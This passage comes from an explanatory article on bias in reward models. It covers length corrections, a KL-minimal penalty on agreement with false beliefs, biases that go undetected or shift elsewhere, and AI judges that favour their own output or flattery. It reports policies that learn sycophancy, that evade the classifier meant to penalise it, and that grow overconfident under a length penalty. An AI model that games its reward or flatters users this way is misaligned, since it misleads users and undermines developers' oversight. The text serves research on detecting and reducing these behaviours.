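Even so, the quality score tends to be higher for longer answers. It matched people's choices in 82.4% of pairs where they chose the longer answer, but in only 45.4% where they chose the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the longer answer must have scored higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. One likely reason is that *ODIN* removes the correlation with length across answers to many prompts, whereas a policy gets more reward by selecting among possible answers to one prompt.

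Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found the same gap in a different length correction. Across all prompts in one test set, the correction lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them length mattered more than before.

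Developers can also edit a finished reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared a model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same correct answers. They took the average difference as the direction that represents length and removed that component before the model calculated its score. This reduced an older model's bias towards long answers. It also reduced the opposite bias in several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias and which sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Average accuracy on a general test stayed close to its original 70%.

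The same method failed on agreement with the user. On questions the reward models otherwise got right, they preferred a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time if the user had suggested it. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to accept correct suggestions. Unlike length, which is easy to separate from correctness, agreement is part of a correct answer when the user is right.

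*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a method that chooses among several edits for each dataset. Accuracy on three tests of superficial biases rose by 7 to 18 percentage points on average. An AI judge also rated policies trained on the edited rewards as less wordy and less sycophantic.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues leave the reward model alone and subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's rate is

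λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁/m₀)).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. Training alone multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty divides them by exp(λ/β), so this λ cancels the increase exactly. If training alone would reduce agreement, the penalty is zero. In the 55% example with β = 0.1, m₁/m₀ is 7.4 and the penalty is 0.20, the same as the reward gap. Agreement then stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%.

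The average reward gap can be a poor estimate of the penalty needed to hold agreement steady. In the earlier example with a few absurd agreeing answers, the gap was slightly negative, but the required penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.40.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the divergence between a corrected policy π and the uncorrected optimum π* into three parts:

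KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(a ‖ a*) + a × KL(π₁ ‖ π₁*) + (1 − a) × KL(π₀ ‖ π₀*).

Here a is the share of answers that agree, π₁ is the distribution among agreeing answers, and π₀ is the distribution among corrections. Asterisks mark the same quantities for π*. A constant penalty scales every agreeing answer's probability by the same factor, so the relative proportions among agreeing answers don't change, and neither do those among corrections. The last two terms are therefore zero. The first term is as small as the limit allows, because agreement falls only to the base model's rate. The policy keeps whatever else it learned about clarity or tone within each group.

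The guarantee is modest, since the corrected policy may still agree with false beliefs 40% of the time if the base model does. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper proposes a single penalty that holds the average rate steady. Agreement can therefore rise on some prompts if it falls on others. The paper proves these results but doesn't test the penalty in training.

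Small errors in the penalty could matter over many rounds. If λ is 0.02 too low in the 55% example, one round raises agreement only from 50% to 55%. If the same error recurs each round, agreement reaches 88% after ten rounds when the reference is updated each round, but stays at 55% when the reference is fixed.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty. They trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activity to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted its score from the reward. A language model gave feedback on 300 poems, in prompts where the user claimed to like or dislike each one. As N rose to 32, best-of-N selection made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward, but less closely with the penalty. This supports the approach, but choosing among 32 answers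 from an unchanged model is a much easier test than reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write sycophantic answers that the classifier misses.

### Undetected and displaced biases

A penalty doesn't correct the bias in answers its detector misses. Suppose that in the 55% example the detector misses one agreeing answer in 20, perhaps because the answer supports the user's belief with selective facts without stating it. If developers set the penalty using this detector, the measured agreement rate is 47.5% both before and after training at β = 0.1. Actual agreement rises from 50% to 62%, because the missed answers keep their full advantage and grow from 2.5% of all answers to 14%.

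Most of these methods also need someone to name the bias beforehand. OpenAI checked for "goblin" only because a researcher happened to notice the word. Automated searches may help. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that recovered known preferences for length and formatting from labelled pairs without anyone specifying them in advance, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the patterns it discovers to build corrective training pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, a reward model can separate relevant from irrelevant features even when the irrelevant ones aren't measured.

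A search can find a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether it is a bias. In safety data, *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the chosen answer, which may be what the developers wanted.

Removing even a correctly identified bias may introduce another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. It plausibly discouraged caution because expressing doubt takes words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have considered the correction a success.

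Length may also be linked to sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy didn't measurably change in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the testers know every answer's true quality, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring the quality of its answers and several other features, including confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed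 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to confirm success. A displaced bias can become the starting point for the next round of training.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

If the bias comes from people's preferences, developers could stop using people to compare answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a language model compare them using written principles. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for this kind of feedback, since rules needn't reward agreement just because raters enjoy it.

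But a model still has to apply the rules, and it may have learned the same preferences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. Judges can also be more biased than humans. The general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored flattery more than humans did.

AI judges tend to prefer their own output, a bias that human raters don't have. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges favoured answers from their own model, even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor their order explained this. Written criteria may not prevent it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study in which judges favoured models from their own family even when scoring against a rubric.

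Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error, because a judge that gets a hard question wrong will often accept the same wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answers than it prefers those of a similarly capable model.

Even a small excess could matter over several rounds. If the judge and the policy come from the same family, the judge favours a style the policy already has, much as typicality bias favours familiar wording. Using judges from several families could offset this, but not a bias they all share, such as a bias towards flattery.

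One advantage of AI judges is that developers can test them cheaply on thousands of rewritten pairs before using them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of four judges had no length bias while the other three did, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the decision to use one. Developers often choose judges by how well they match human choices, but when those choices are biased, the best match may be the judge that most closely reproduces the bias.
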